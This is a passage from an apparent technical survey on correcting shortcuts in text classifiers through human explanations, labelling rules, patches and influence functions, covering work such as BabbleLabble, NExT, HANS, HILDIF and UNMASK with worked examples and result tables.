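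| Reading | Output for the Ridsdale sentence | What the filters do |
|---|---|---|
| "her husband" comes immediately before person 2 | 1 | Keep it |
| "her husband" is to the right of person 2 | 0 | Reject it, because the output differs from the annotator's label |
| The sentence contains a person 2 | 1 | Reject it, because it labels every text as true |
| "her husband" comes anywhere before person 2 | 1 | Reject it, because the first reading is more specific |

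The filters also remove functions that duplicate another function's labels. None of the filters requires extra labelled data. The parser turned 30 explanations for the marriage task into 156 functions, only 10% of which were correct translations. The filters kept 19 functions, of which 84% were correct. Since BabbleLabble keeps at most one function per explanation, at least 11 of the 30 explanations went unused. Most failures came from unfamiliar phrasing, such as "the order of appearance is X, Y" instead of "X comes before Y".

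A better parser would hardly have helped. When Hancock and colleagues replaced the parser's output with correct translations made by hand, the average F1 over three tasks rose only from 46.6 to 46.8. Without the filters, the average was 31.2. Some misreadings were more accurate than the correct translations. For example, one annotator gave "husband" right before person 1 as a sign of marriage. The correct translation was 13.6% accurate, while a misreading that replaced person 1 with person 2 was 66.2% accurate.

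This tolerance helps people who only want a classifier that takes little effort to build. It is less desirable in debugging, where people want to know that the model has adopted the correction they wrote and not a similar one that happens to score well.

### When the rules disagree

The remaining functions often give different labels to the same text. BabbleLabble combines them with a statistical model that estimates how accurate each function is. If $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the output of function $i$ on text $j$, and $y_j$ is the unknown true label, the model is

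$$p(\Lambda, Y) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_j \sum_i u_i\,\mathbb{1}\{\Lambda_{ij} \neq 0\} + w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{\Lambda_{ij} = y_j\}\Bigr)$$

The weight $u_i$ reflects how often a function gives an answer, and $w_i$ reflects how often its answer is right. In this model, a function that is right with probability $a$ when it answers has $w_i = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The probability that a text's label is "true" is the logistic function of the sum of $w_i$ over the functions that answer "true" minus the sum over those that answer "false".

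Suppose the "her husband" function is 90% accurate, which gives it a weight of 2.20. It labels a pair as married, while two functions that are 60% accurate, with weights of 0.41 each, label it as unmarried. The difference is 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39, so the pair gets a probability of 0.80 of being married, whereas a majority vote would have labeled it unmarried.

The model can estimate these accuracies without true labels because more accurate functions agree with the others more often. If the three functions label every text and make independent errors, the 90% accurate function agrees with each 60% accurate function on 58% of texts (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The two 60% accurate functions agree with each other on 52%. Only one set of accuracies above 50% would produce these agreement rates.

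That reasoning fails when rules share a mistake. If several people wrote rules based on Keith's name, his university and his signature, the rules would agree on most posts, so the model would rate them as accurate. The filters probably wouldn't remove these rules, since they wouldn't label exactly the same posts.

In the last step, a logistic regression classifier trains on the estimated probabilities. It can learn patterns that no explanation mentioned. For example, in a task about chemicals that cause diseases, it gave a high weight to the phrase "could produce a" between the names of the chemical and the disease. On average, it scored 4.3 points higher than the combined functions on their own. The classifier can pick up a shortcut in the same way if the shortcut often occurs alongside the words in the rules.

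### How many labels an explanation replaces

Hancock and colleagues compared 30 explanations with ordinary training on individual labels. Collecting 30 explanations took as long as collecting 60 labels.

| Task | F1 with 30 explanations | F1 with 60 labels | Labels needed for the same F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
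| Proteins and kinases | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

This cuts annotation time by a factor ranging from about 2.5 for proteins to 50 for married couples. They describe it as 5 to 100 times faster because they compare the number of inputs annotated rather than the time spent. Only 8% of the pairs in the marriage task were married, so 60 random labels would include about five positive examples, which partly explains why labels did poorly on that task.

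The comparison also leaves out some of the work. For the disease task, someone translated labelling functions from an earlier research project into English, so the effort of devising them isn't counted. Both methods also used between 773 and 2,796 labelled examples to choose settings such as the learning rate. The development set for proteins had 1,011 examples. Training on 1,000 labels gave an F1 of 57.6, so a developer with that set would have done better to train on it.

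Using the rules to produce labels seems to work better than using them as features. Other researchers had earlier added each rule's output to the classifier's input as an extra feature. On the same three tasks, this gave an average F1 of 37.1, compared with 46.6 for BabbleLabble, because features can't benefit from unlabelled text.

### Loose matching

People tend to write rules that fit the text in front of them too closely. *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a restaurant review that is positive because "fair" directly precedes "price". The rule misses "a reasonable price" and "a fair enough price". On their own, such rules had F1 scores of only 7.7 on restaurant reviews and 13.1 on laptop reviews.

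Their system, NExT, replaces each yes-or-no condition with a score between 0 and 1. A neural network scores how similar a phrase is to the word in the rule. A distance condition gets a reduced score if the text narrowly breaks it, but conditions about left and right stay strict. The system multiplies the scores for a word and its position, and combines separate conditions with

$$p_1 \wedge p_2 = \max(p_1 + p_2 - 1,\ 0), \qquad p_1 \vee p_2 = \min(p_1 + p_2,\ 1)$$

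For example, if "reasonable" matches "fair" at 0.8 and being one word too far away multiplies the score by 0.7, then "a reasonable enough price" scores 0.56. If the rule also requires a word like "delicious" and the review has one that scores 0.9, the total is 0.56 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.46. NExT gives each unlabelled text the label of its best-matching rule and gives texts with higher scores more weight in training.

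The looser matching helped on all four datasets. On TACRED, where the task is to name the relation between two entities in a sentence, NExT reached an F1 of 45.6. The same type of network scored 41.4 when trained only on strict matches, and 30.4 when trained on as many ordinary labels as annotators could produce in the same time. Nearly all the gain came from matching similar words. F1 fell to 41.8 without this matching, but only to 44.6 with strict distances.

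On TACRED, training with 170 explanations worked about as well as training with 2,500 labels. Explaining a label roughly doubles the annotation time, so the explanations took about a seventh as long to collect.

### Rules about which words should count

BabbleLabble and NExT use a person's reasons only to produce labels. The classifier may still predict those labels based on other features. *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets people write rules about the attribution scores themselves.

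They wanted to adapt a trained classifier to texts from a new source when its original training data were no longer available. Annotators labelled a text from the new source, then saw the classifier's prediction and a heat map of word scores computed by sampling and occlusion, the method used earlier for identity words. If the heat map looked wrong, they described the pattern and wrote which scores should rise or fall.

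A rule could also concern the interaction between two phrases $p$ and $q$, defined as

$$\varphi(p, q; x) = \phi(p; x) - \phi_{-q}(p; x)$$

where $\phi(p;x)$ is the attribution score of $p$ in text $x$, and $\phi_{-q}(p;x)$ is its score once a mask hides $q$. In the earlier invented example, "Muslim" had a score of 2.5 beside an insult and 1 without it, so the interaction is 1.5. An annotator could ask for a lower score for the word alone and a higher one for the combination.

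One rule came from the film review sentence "They prove more distressing than attractive", which the classifier had labelled positive. The annotator's rule gave the label "negative" to sentences with a negative word followed immediately by "than" and a positive word. The annotator also asked for a higher score for "distressing". The system then matched this rule to "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining".

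To find such matches, the system compares phrases by the similarity of their BERT representations. It also loosens distances. If the rule allows a distance of $d_{\text{ref}}$ words and the actual distance $d$ is larger, the score is

$$z = \max\left(1 - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{d - d_{\text{ref}}}{|d_{\text{ref}}| + 1}\right)^2,\ 0\right)$$

With a limit of one word and an actual distance of three, $z$ is 0.75. If the word match scores 0.9, the combined score is 0.9 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.65. That would count as a match in the sentiment task, where the threshold was 0.6, but not in one of the hate speech tasks, where it was 0.7.

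The matched texts then train the classifier with the loss

$$L = L' + \alpha\left[\sum_{c,\,p}\bigl(\phi^c(p) - t^c_p\bigr)^2 + \sum_{c,\,\{p,q\}}\bigl(\varphi^c(p,q) - \tau^c_{p,q}\bigr)^2\right]$$

$L'$ is the usual classification loss on the labels that the rules assign. The first sum moves word scores for each class $c$ towards their targets, and the second does the same for interactions. A target is 1 if the annotator asked for a higher score and 0 if they asked for a lower one. Phrases that no rule mentions have no target.

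### Moving a hate speech classifier to Gab

For hate speech, Yao and colleagues adapted classifiers from the HatEval tweets and the Stormfront forum to posts from Gab. Annotators spent 80 minutes on the first transfer and wrote 34 explanations. The second took 94 minutes and produced 40. The table gives results for BERT-Large, with the false positive equality difference (FPED) between identity words in percentage points:

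| Training on Gab posts | From HatEval: F1 | From HatEval: FPED | From Stormfront: F1 | From Stormfront: FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 124.3 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| Ordinary labels, same annotation time | 40.7 | 175.1 | 45.0 | 24.3 |
| Same, with a penalty for departing from the original predictions | 43.3 | 132.7 | 48.8 | 23.4 |
| Target scores from the rules | 37.5 | 55.5 | 45.7 | 0.5 |
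| Target scores and labels from the rules | 46.1 | 15.3 | 52.2 | 10.0 |
| All 22,132 labels | 52.5 | 98.0 | 53.8 | 142.3 |

The Stormfront classifier trained with 40 explanations scored within two points of one trained with 22,132 labels, and was far less biased. This is the best result for written rules in hate speech, but it depends on the model. With RoBERTa-Base, the full method also raised F1 by 10 to 14 points, but bias (FPED) rose from 61.6 to 97.8 for HatEval and from 43.8 to 77.5 for Stormfront. Target scores alone lowered FPED in both cases, so the labels from the rules caused the increase, probably because annotators wrote explanations only for hateful posts, and at least a quarter of the posts that matched them were not hateful.

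In experiments with BERT-Base, labels from strict matches alone raised F1 from 29.5 to 45.1 on HatEval and from 42.1 to 49.0 on Stormfront. Adding the target scores raised F1 by only another 1.5 to 2.1 points, but it cut FPED by about 40%. The evidence for including interactions is weaker. In a test without the rules' labels, adding interactions to word scores raised F1 by 1 to 3 points, which is within the variation between runs, and also raised FPED.

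Loose matching also added little here. Strict matching found 329 Gab posts for the HatEval rules, 75.1% of them correctly labelled. Loose matching found 370, with 69.2% correct. If the larger set includes the smaller one, only about 9 of the 41 additional posts were labelled correctly. Because loose matches were less accurate, Yao and colleagues took their labels from strict matches and used the loose ones only for target scores. In the sentiment task, where a rule can use ordinary words for good and bad, about 84% of the additional matches were correct.

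On average, annotators took 12 seconds to label a post, 5 to inspect the heat map and 25 to write an explanation. They found something to correct in only about 15% of the Gab posts, so most of the time went into reading. The 80 minutes roughly match these figures for one annotator and seem to leave out the two others who checked each explanation. The researchers also used 2,766 labelled Gab posts to choose settings and decide when to stop training, about seven times the 394 labels in the comparison for HatEval.

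### Judging rules instead of writing them

To write a useful rule, people have to know where the classifier is weak. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, had a program search for weaknesses and asked people only to judge what it found. The rules replace one expression with another that means the same, such as "movie" with "film". If this changes a prediction, the classifier has a bug. The search has four steps:

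1. Translate correctly classified sentences into Portuguese and French and back, and keep the paraphrases that change the prediction.
2. Turn each change into replacement rules, some with exact words and some with parts of speech, such as "What" plus any noun becoming "Which" plus the same noun.
3. Drop rules that preserve the meaning in fewer than 90% of cases, according to a score from the translation model.
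4. Choose a small set of rules that together change as many predictions as possible with little overlap.

A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews got 2% of its correct predictions wrong after "film" replaced "movie", and 4% after "was" replaced "is".

The researchers recruited 26 people who had taken at least a graduate course in machine learning or language processing. The participants first wrote up to ten rules of their own and immediately saw how many predictions each one changed. Then they accepted or rejected 20 rules from the program.

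| | Sentiment | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people's own rules changed | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Correct predictions that the accepted rules changed | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| Minutes spent judging rules | 5.4 | 10.1 |
| Rules accepted out of 20 | 17.3 | 8.7 |

People found three to five times as many errors by judging rules that a program had generated as by writing their own, and they took less time. Their review was still necessary, since they rejected more than half of the program's rules for questions about images. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which can change a question's meaning.

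To repair the sentiment classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues took the 16 rules that at least 20 participants had accepted, applied them to the training sentences, and added the results as new examples. The error rate on sentences rewritten with these rules fell from 12.6% to 3.4%. The error rate on ordinary sentences went from 22.1% to 21.3%, a change that retraining alone can cause. The test used the same 16 rules as the training, so it is unclear whether the classifier also became less sensitive to other rewordings.

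This method finds only faults that rephrasing exposes. It can miss a classifier's reliance on "keith", because a name has no synonym and the classifier may give the same answer however one rephrases the rest of the post.

### Patches for a trained model

In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) trained a model to follow written corrections, called patches, so that developers could add or withdraw them without retraining. Each patch has the form "if condition, then consequence". For example, a patch can specify that if a review describes food as "bomb", then the food is good.

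For a text $x$, one part of the model estimates the probability $g(x,c)$ that the condition $c$ holds. Another makes a new prediction $\mathcal{I}(x,q)$ with the consequence $q$ as a hint. The final prediction mixes this with the original prediction $f(x)$:

$$\text{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\,\mathcal{I}(x,q) + \bigl(1 - g(x,c)\bigr) f(x)$$

Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.30 probability of being positive. If $g = 0.9$ and the new prediction is 0.95, the result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. For "The police found a bomb in the restaurant", $g$ should be close to zero, so the original prediction barely changes. If the patch names a label instead of giving a hint, that label replaces $\mathcal{I}(x,q)$.

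Murty and colleagues taught the language model T5-large to do this with artificial sentences built from templates. A model could label such sentences correctly without using the patch, because it had already learned that "yummy" is positive. They therefore replaced descriptive words with invented ones, such as "wug" and "zubin", whose meaning changed between examples and was given only in the patch. Without these words in training, accuracy on tests that required the patch fell from 70.6% to 55.6%.

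They then wrote patches for real datasets after looking at 10 to 20 errors in each:

| Test data | Patches | Original model | Pattern-matching rules | Patched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews that mention stars (accuracy) | 2 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Yelp reviews with slang (accuracy) | 6 | 89.1 | 91.9 | 93.2 |
| Clothing reviews (accuracy) | 2 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| Married couples (F1) | 7 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 72.9 |

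The pattern-matching rules acted on exact words. One treated a review as negative because the writer deducted one star from an otherwise excellent rating.

Fine-tuning needed over 100 labelled examples to match the patches on the reviews with stars and on the married couples. On slang it needed only 16, but the fine-tuned model then did worse on sentences that used the same words literally, while the patched model still got all of those right. Patches save fewer labels than this difference, because finding errors to patch can also take labels. The model was right on 93.6% of the reviews with stars before patching, so a developer would have to check about 150 labelled reviews to find ten errors, and so patches save labels mainly when users report the errors themselves.

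Patches can also interact unexpectedly. Six of the seven patches for married couples lowered F1 when used alone, but all seven together raised it by 7 points. The model often overestimated $g$, so a patch used alone affected unrelated texts. With all seven, the model applied only the patch with the highest $g$, which was usually a better fit. Even then, the chosen patch's condition held in only 43% of the cases where the prediction changed. A developer therefore can't assume that a patch tested alone will behave the same way in the full set. Because only one patch applies to each text, the model also can't combine a patch stating that caviar is a food with another about overpowering food.

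### Who can write the rules?

The people in these experiments had more help or training than most users would. BabbleLabble's annotators received a list of the expressions that the parser supports, as did the Mechanical Turk workers who wrote explanations for NExT. Yao and colleagues used computer science graduate students as annotators. Even so, their parser translated only about 85% of the students' explanations correctly at first, and the rest required additions to its dictionary. The extended parser correctly translated 92.2% of 116 new explanations.

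*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared three ways for ordinary people to build a filter for online comments: labelling examples, writing rules and prompting a large language model. Participants understood the rule system's mistakes best. They found prompts about as hard to correct as rules, and one participant could not work out why a prompted filter had removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Some added labelled examples to their prompts. A prompt may be easier to write at first, but fixing it still requires working out how the model interpreted the words.

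### Language models in place of the parser

A language model can accept phrasings that a handwritten grammar rejects. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) used a text-to-text transformer to translate explanations into labelling functions. Later systems also had a language model write the explanations.

Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, began by grouping validation texts by meaning and selecting the groups with unusually many errors. GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each group. A second model, Mixtral, checked which texts fitted it, and GPT-3.5 revised the description until it covered more than 80% of the group and less than 20% of other texts, for at most five rounds. GPT-3.5 then wrote new training examples from the description. The table gives the accuracy of a small classifier, DistilBERT, with 1,000 new examples:

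| New examples | Types of question | News topics | Sentiment of COVID tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Written from sample texts, no description | 78.0 | 80.7 | 48.1 |
| Written from the first description | 79.0 | 81.0 | 48.6 |
| Written from the revised description | 79.2 | 83.4 | 49.1 |

Most of the improvement on questions and news came from having more examples. The revised descriptions made a significant difference only for news. Menon and Srivastava measured accuracy on the same validation texts in which they had looked for errors, so the gains on new texts may be smaller. Participants who read the descriptions were also 25% better at recognizing further texts of the problematic kind than participants who saw only examples.

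In 2025 and 2026, researchers have also had language models write labelling functions directly. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) uses a code-generating model for this and reports promising results against functions designed by people. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) shows a model labelled sentences and asks for functions with at most ten keywords or search patterns, which should be general and not overly specific. (Similarly, Ravuru and Srivastava have a model write suspected shortcuts as tests that a computer can run.)

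These systems remove the work of writing rules, but they also remove the person who knows which patterns are reasons for the label. An instruction to avoid specific keywords might stop a model from proposing "keith" for atheism posts, but the model might still propose "posting", which looks general. A person could catch such a word by reading a list of ten keywords. This is harder with *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026), which covers more texts by adding functions based on statistical regularities in the corpus and on a pretrained model's representations. In 20 Newsgroups, such functions could pick up the headers and the posters' names.

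## Natural language inference: shortcuts that are not single words

Most of the repairs described so far require someone to identify the words at fault. Natural language inference, the sentence-pair task of MultiNLI, has some shortcuts that are not tied to particular words. Each pair consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis, and its label is "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise), "contradiction" or "neutral".

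### How the shortcuts got into the data

For MultiNLI and an older dataset, SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In one SNLI premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock, the neutral one is that she wants to provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she is not taking money. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that workers repeatedly made the premise vaguer for entailment, added a purpose or a detail for neutral, and negated something for contradiction.

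These habits can reveal the label without the premise. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis correctly labeled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, while always guessing the most common label would give about 35%. *IndoNLI* (2021), which introduces an Indonesian dataset, cites higher figures for hypothesis-only models, about 69% and 62%. The hypothesis's length is also a clue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

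Another shortcut uses both sentences, predicting entailment when every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise. It fails on an example from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". In the MultiNLI training set, they counted 2,158 pairs with this overlap that are labelled entailment and only 261 that aren't. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those 133 with a second shortcut about negation, without giving up the first.

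To test for the overlap shortcut, they generated HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed. It has three categories:

| Category | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap (same words, any order) | The doctors visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence (a run of consecutive words) | The senator near the lawyer danced | The lawyer danced |
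| Constituent (a complete clause) | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist | The actor slept |

BERT classified about 84% of the MultiNLI test pairs correctly. On HANS it labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly but did far worse than chance on the non-entailed pairs, scoring 0% on those that swap subject and object. Mechanical Turk workers scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others, so people don't seem to share the bias.

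However, HANS probably exaggerates the problem. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares HANS with MultiNLI pairs that have high overlap but no entailment. BERT scored 12.9% on the HANS pairs and 82.5% on the MultiNLI ones, and RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "probably", so a low score partly reflects unfamiliar grammar.

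### Why "ignore this word" cannot express the repair

McCoy and colleagues' first two examples show the difficulty:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor | The actor paid the judge | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge | The actor paid the judge | No |

Both premises contain the same words, and the hypotheses are identical. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word therefore gives both pairs the same score and gets one of them wrong. Deleting words or changing their weights can't fix this, because the correct label depends on whether the premise and hypothesis match on who pays whom.

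A neural network can take word order into account, but a person looking at its highlighted words still has nothing to strike out. Joshi, Pan and He changed one word at a time in a hypothesis about the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor":

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor | Entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor | Neutral |
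| The actor paid the guard | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | Entailment |

"Actor", "paid" and "doctor" are all legitimate evidence. A model that ignored "doctor" could not tell the first hypothesis from the fourth.

They describe this with two probabilities from the theory of causation. For an example with feature $x$ and label $y$, the probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when something else replaces $x$. For an example with neither, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding $x$ produces $y$. A director's name in a film review has low values for both, so a model should ignore it. Word overlap is often necessary for entailment but isn't sufficient, and the same is true of "not" in many contradictions. A model should use such features, but only together with the rest of the evidence.

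Whether "not" is a shortcut depends on the definition. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two definitions of a spurious correlation. One includes every correlation between a single input feature and the label, while the other includes only those with no direct causal explanation. The second seems more useful for debugging, since the first would classify "not" as spurious even where it creates the contradiction.

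Lowering the score of one overlapping word can leave the overlap shortcut in place. Suppose a classifier adds 1 for each noun or verb in the hypothesis that also occurs in the premise, subtracts 2, and predicts entailment if the result is positive. For the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The judge paid the actor", it computes 3 − 2 = 1 and wrongly predicts entailment. If a user sets the score of "judge" to zero, the total drops to 0, which corrects the prediction. But overlap still goes with entailment in 89% of the MultiNLI pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted, so retraining may raise the other words' scores. If "paid" and "actor" rise to 1.5 each, the total is 1 again and the error returns. With "doctor" in place of "judge" in both sentences, the total is now 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 2, up from 1, so the classifier is more confident in the same wrong answer.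 Yao and colleagues' interaction scores could link "judge" to "paid", but the pair would still need a different score depending on who was paying.

Erasing the whole cue from the model is no better. Joshi, Pan and He edited RoBERTa-large's representations, repeatedly removing the information that let a linear classifier detect high overlap. Once most of this information was gone, accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment. Erasing an irrelevant cue, a "!!" they had added to some hypotheses, had little effect.

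When a shortcut depends on length or style, there may be no word to highlight. If a model predicts "neutral" because a hypothesis is long, every word adds to the length, so no particular word explains the prediction. Even a clear highlight can be ambiguous. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, point out that a strong highlight on "not" doesn't show whether the model ignores the context. They grouped texts by their highlighted words instead of reading them one at a time. Among 2,500 film reviews that BERT had classified as negative, one group had "10", "4", "3" and "/" as its top terms, because the reviewers had included their ratings. Grouping texts this way helps people find patterns, but only patterns that involve particular words.

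### Tracing a prediction to the training data

An explanation can also consist of training examples. A person may see what several sentence pairs have in common even if no single word reveals it. Influence functions find these examples by estimating how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied them to BERT. The influence of training example $z_i$ on the prediction for $z$ is

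$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, z) = \nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$ measures how the loss on the training example changes with the model's parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, and multiplying the gradient by its inverse estimates how the example changes the parameters. Multiplying the result by $\nabla_\theta L(z)$, where the loss uses the label that the model predicted, gives the effect on the prediction. A positive value means that the training example supports the prediction.

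Suppose a logistic regression has one weight for overlap and one for negation. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $H$ be the identity matrix. For a pair with overlap and no negation, the classifier predicts entailment with probability 0.9, so the gradient for that prediction is (0.9 − 1) × (1, 0) = (−0.1, 0).

| Training pair | Its gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, entailed | (−0.1, 0) | +0.01 |
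| Overlap, not entailed | (0.9, 0) | −0.09 |
| Negation without overlap, not entailed | (0, 0.2) | 0 |

The supporting and opposing examples both have overlap. Someone reading them could recognize the cue, although the classifier never named it.

Han and colleagues found the same pattern in a real case. BERT correctly decided that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pairs that most supported this decision included "Because you're having fun" paired with itself, and "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". None of these pairs shows how passives work, so BERT probably got the answer right because of the word overlap between the two sentences.

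To check the method, they removed the most supportive 10% of the training examples for each test pair and retrained. BERT's confidence in its predictions on 30 HANS pairs fell by an average of 11.6 percentage points, while removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the retrieved examples matter as a group, but not that their exact ranking is right. The method is mathematically guaranteed to be accurate only for convex models, and BERT isn't one. It is also slow, taking about ten minutes on a graphics card to score 10,000 training examples for one prediction.

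### HILDIF: rating the retrieved examples

Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, turned these explanations into a repair. The procedure starts with a BERT model trained on MultiNLI:

1. Choose a few validation pairs, called anchor points, that show the suspected fault.
2. For each anchor, use a faster approximation of influence functions to retrieve the training pairs that should most reduce the model's error on it.
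3. Ask a person how similar each retrieved pair is to the anchor, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). "Similar" means that both pairs contain the same heuristic or artifact.
4. Create ten new versions of the retrieved pair for every point of its rating, by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into another language and back. A pair rated 4 produces 40 versions with the original label.
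5. Fine-tune the model on the new pairs.

The person never has to say which word is wrong. One anchor pairs the premise "From Cockpit Country to St. Ann's Bay" with a hypothesis that reverses the two places. A retrieved pair about different places or people could get a 5 if it also reversed their order.

One expert user rated the examples for five anchors. The table gives percent accuracy on HANS with 20 retrieved pairs per anchor, averaged over three models. The last column is the average accuracy over entailed and non-entailed pairs in all three categories, so a model that always predicts entailment would score 50.

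| Version | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 51.1 |
| Chosen anchors, with ratings | 20.8 | 18.8 | 41.6 | 60.7 |
| Chosen anchors, every pair rated 5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 32.3 | 55.6 |
| Random anchors, with ratings | 2.1 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 53.2 |

The ratings clearly helped when the anchors were well chosen. The version without the ratings produced at least as many new pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The repair lowered accuracy on entailed pairs from 99.0% to 90.8% in the constituent category and from 99.6% to 92.7% in the overlap category. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed close to the original.

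With random anchors, the ratings achieved little. Zylberajch and colleagues suggest that most of those pairs fitted either several heuristics or none, which made them hard to compare. Much of the human knowledge therefore came from the choice of anchors, and the person choosing them already knew which heuristics HANS would test. The experiment does not show whether someone without that knowledge could find the fault, or whether non-experts would give useful ratings. The synonyms may also have weakened the repair, because changing a word in only one of the two sentences reduces the overlap that the pair was supposed to illustrate.

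If someone can describe the missing examples, generating them directly works better. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and BERT then did very well on HANS. But when they left entailed passives out of the added pairs and kept the non-entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting data can have a similar effect. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

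### Influence tuning

HILDIF uses influence scores to choose training data. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, made the scores themselves a training target. Their idea is that if a cue is irrelevant, training examples with the same label should influence a prediction equally whether or not they share the cue. They measure influence by the cosine similarity of two gradients, which avoids computing $H^{-1}$ and prevents a few examples with very large gradients from dominating. For a chosen example $z$, the additional loss is

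$$J = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{I}(a_i, z) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{I}(b_i, z)\right)^2$$

where the $a_i$ have the same label and the same cue as $z$, and the $b_i$ have the same label but a different cue. If the averages are 0.40 and 0.25, the loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. Training alternates between this loss and the usual one.

Influence tuning was tested on two artificial tasks. In the first, BERT had to tell short sentences from long ones, and an extra first word matched the label in 90% of the training sentences but only half of the test sentences. Influence tuning raised test accuracy from 76.0% to 80.5%, compared with 85.0% for a model trained without the extra word. On the second task, which was grammatical, it raised accuracy from 75.3% to 88.2%. Adversarial training, which penalizes a model for representing the cue, reached 78.4% and 83.4%, respectively.

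The loss does not refer to words, so the cue could also be overlap or length. But someone has to know the cue and label training examples for it. No users took part in these experiments, and Han and Tsvetkov did not test the method on HANS.

### UNMASK: shortcuts as executable tests

Ravuru and Srivastava avoid the labelling by describing each suspected shortcut as a line of Python code that is true or false for any pair. One such test checks whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise, which no highlight could show. Their system, UNMASK, works as follows:

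1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and writes tests for superficial patterns. On MultiNLI it produced 625, of which 172 remained after the system had repaired faulty tests and removed duplicates.
2. **Filter.** For each test and label, the system checks whether pairs that pass the test have that label unusually often. The association has to appear in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The ten tests with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision go on to the next step.
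3. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the test becomes false but the label stays the same. The code checks the pattern, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label drops by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.
4. **Retrain.** The confirmed tests divide the training data into groups, such as entailed pairs with high overlap and contradictory pairs with high overlap, which a debiasing method can then balance.

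UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them, with the drop for BERT in percentage points:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
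| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

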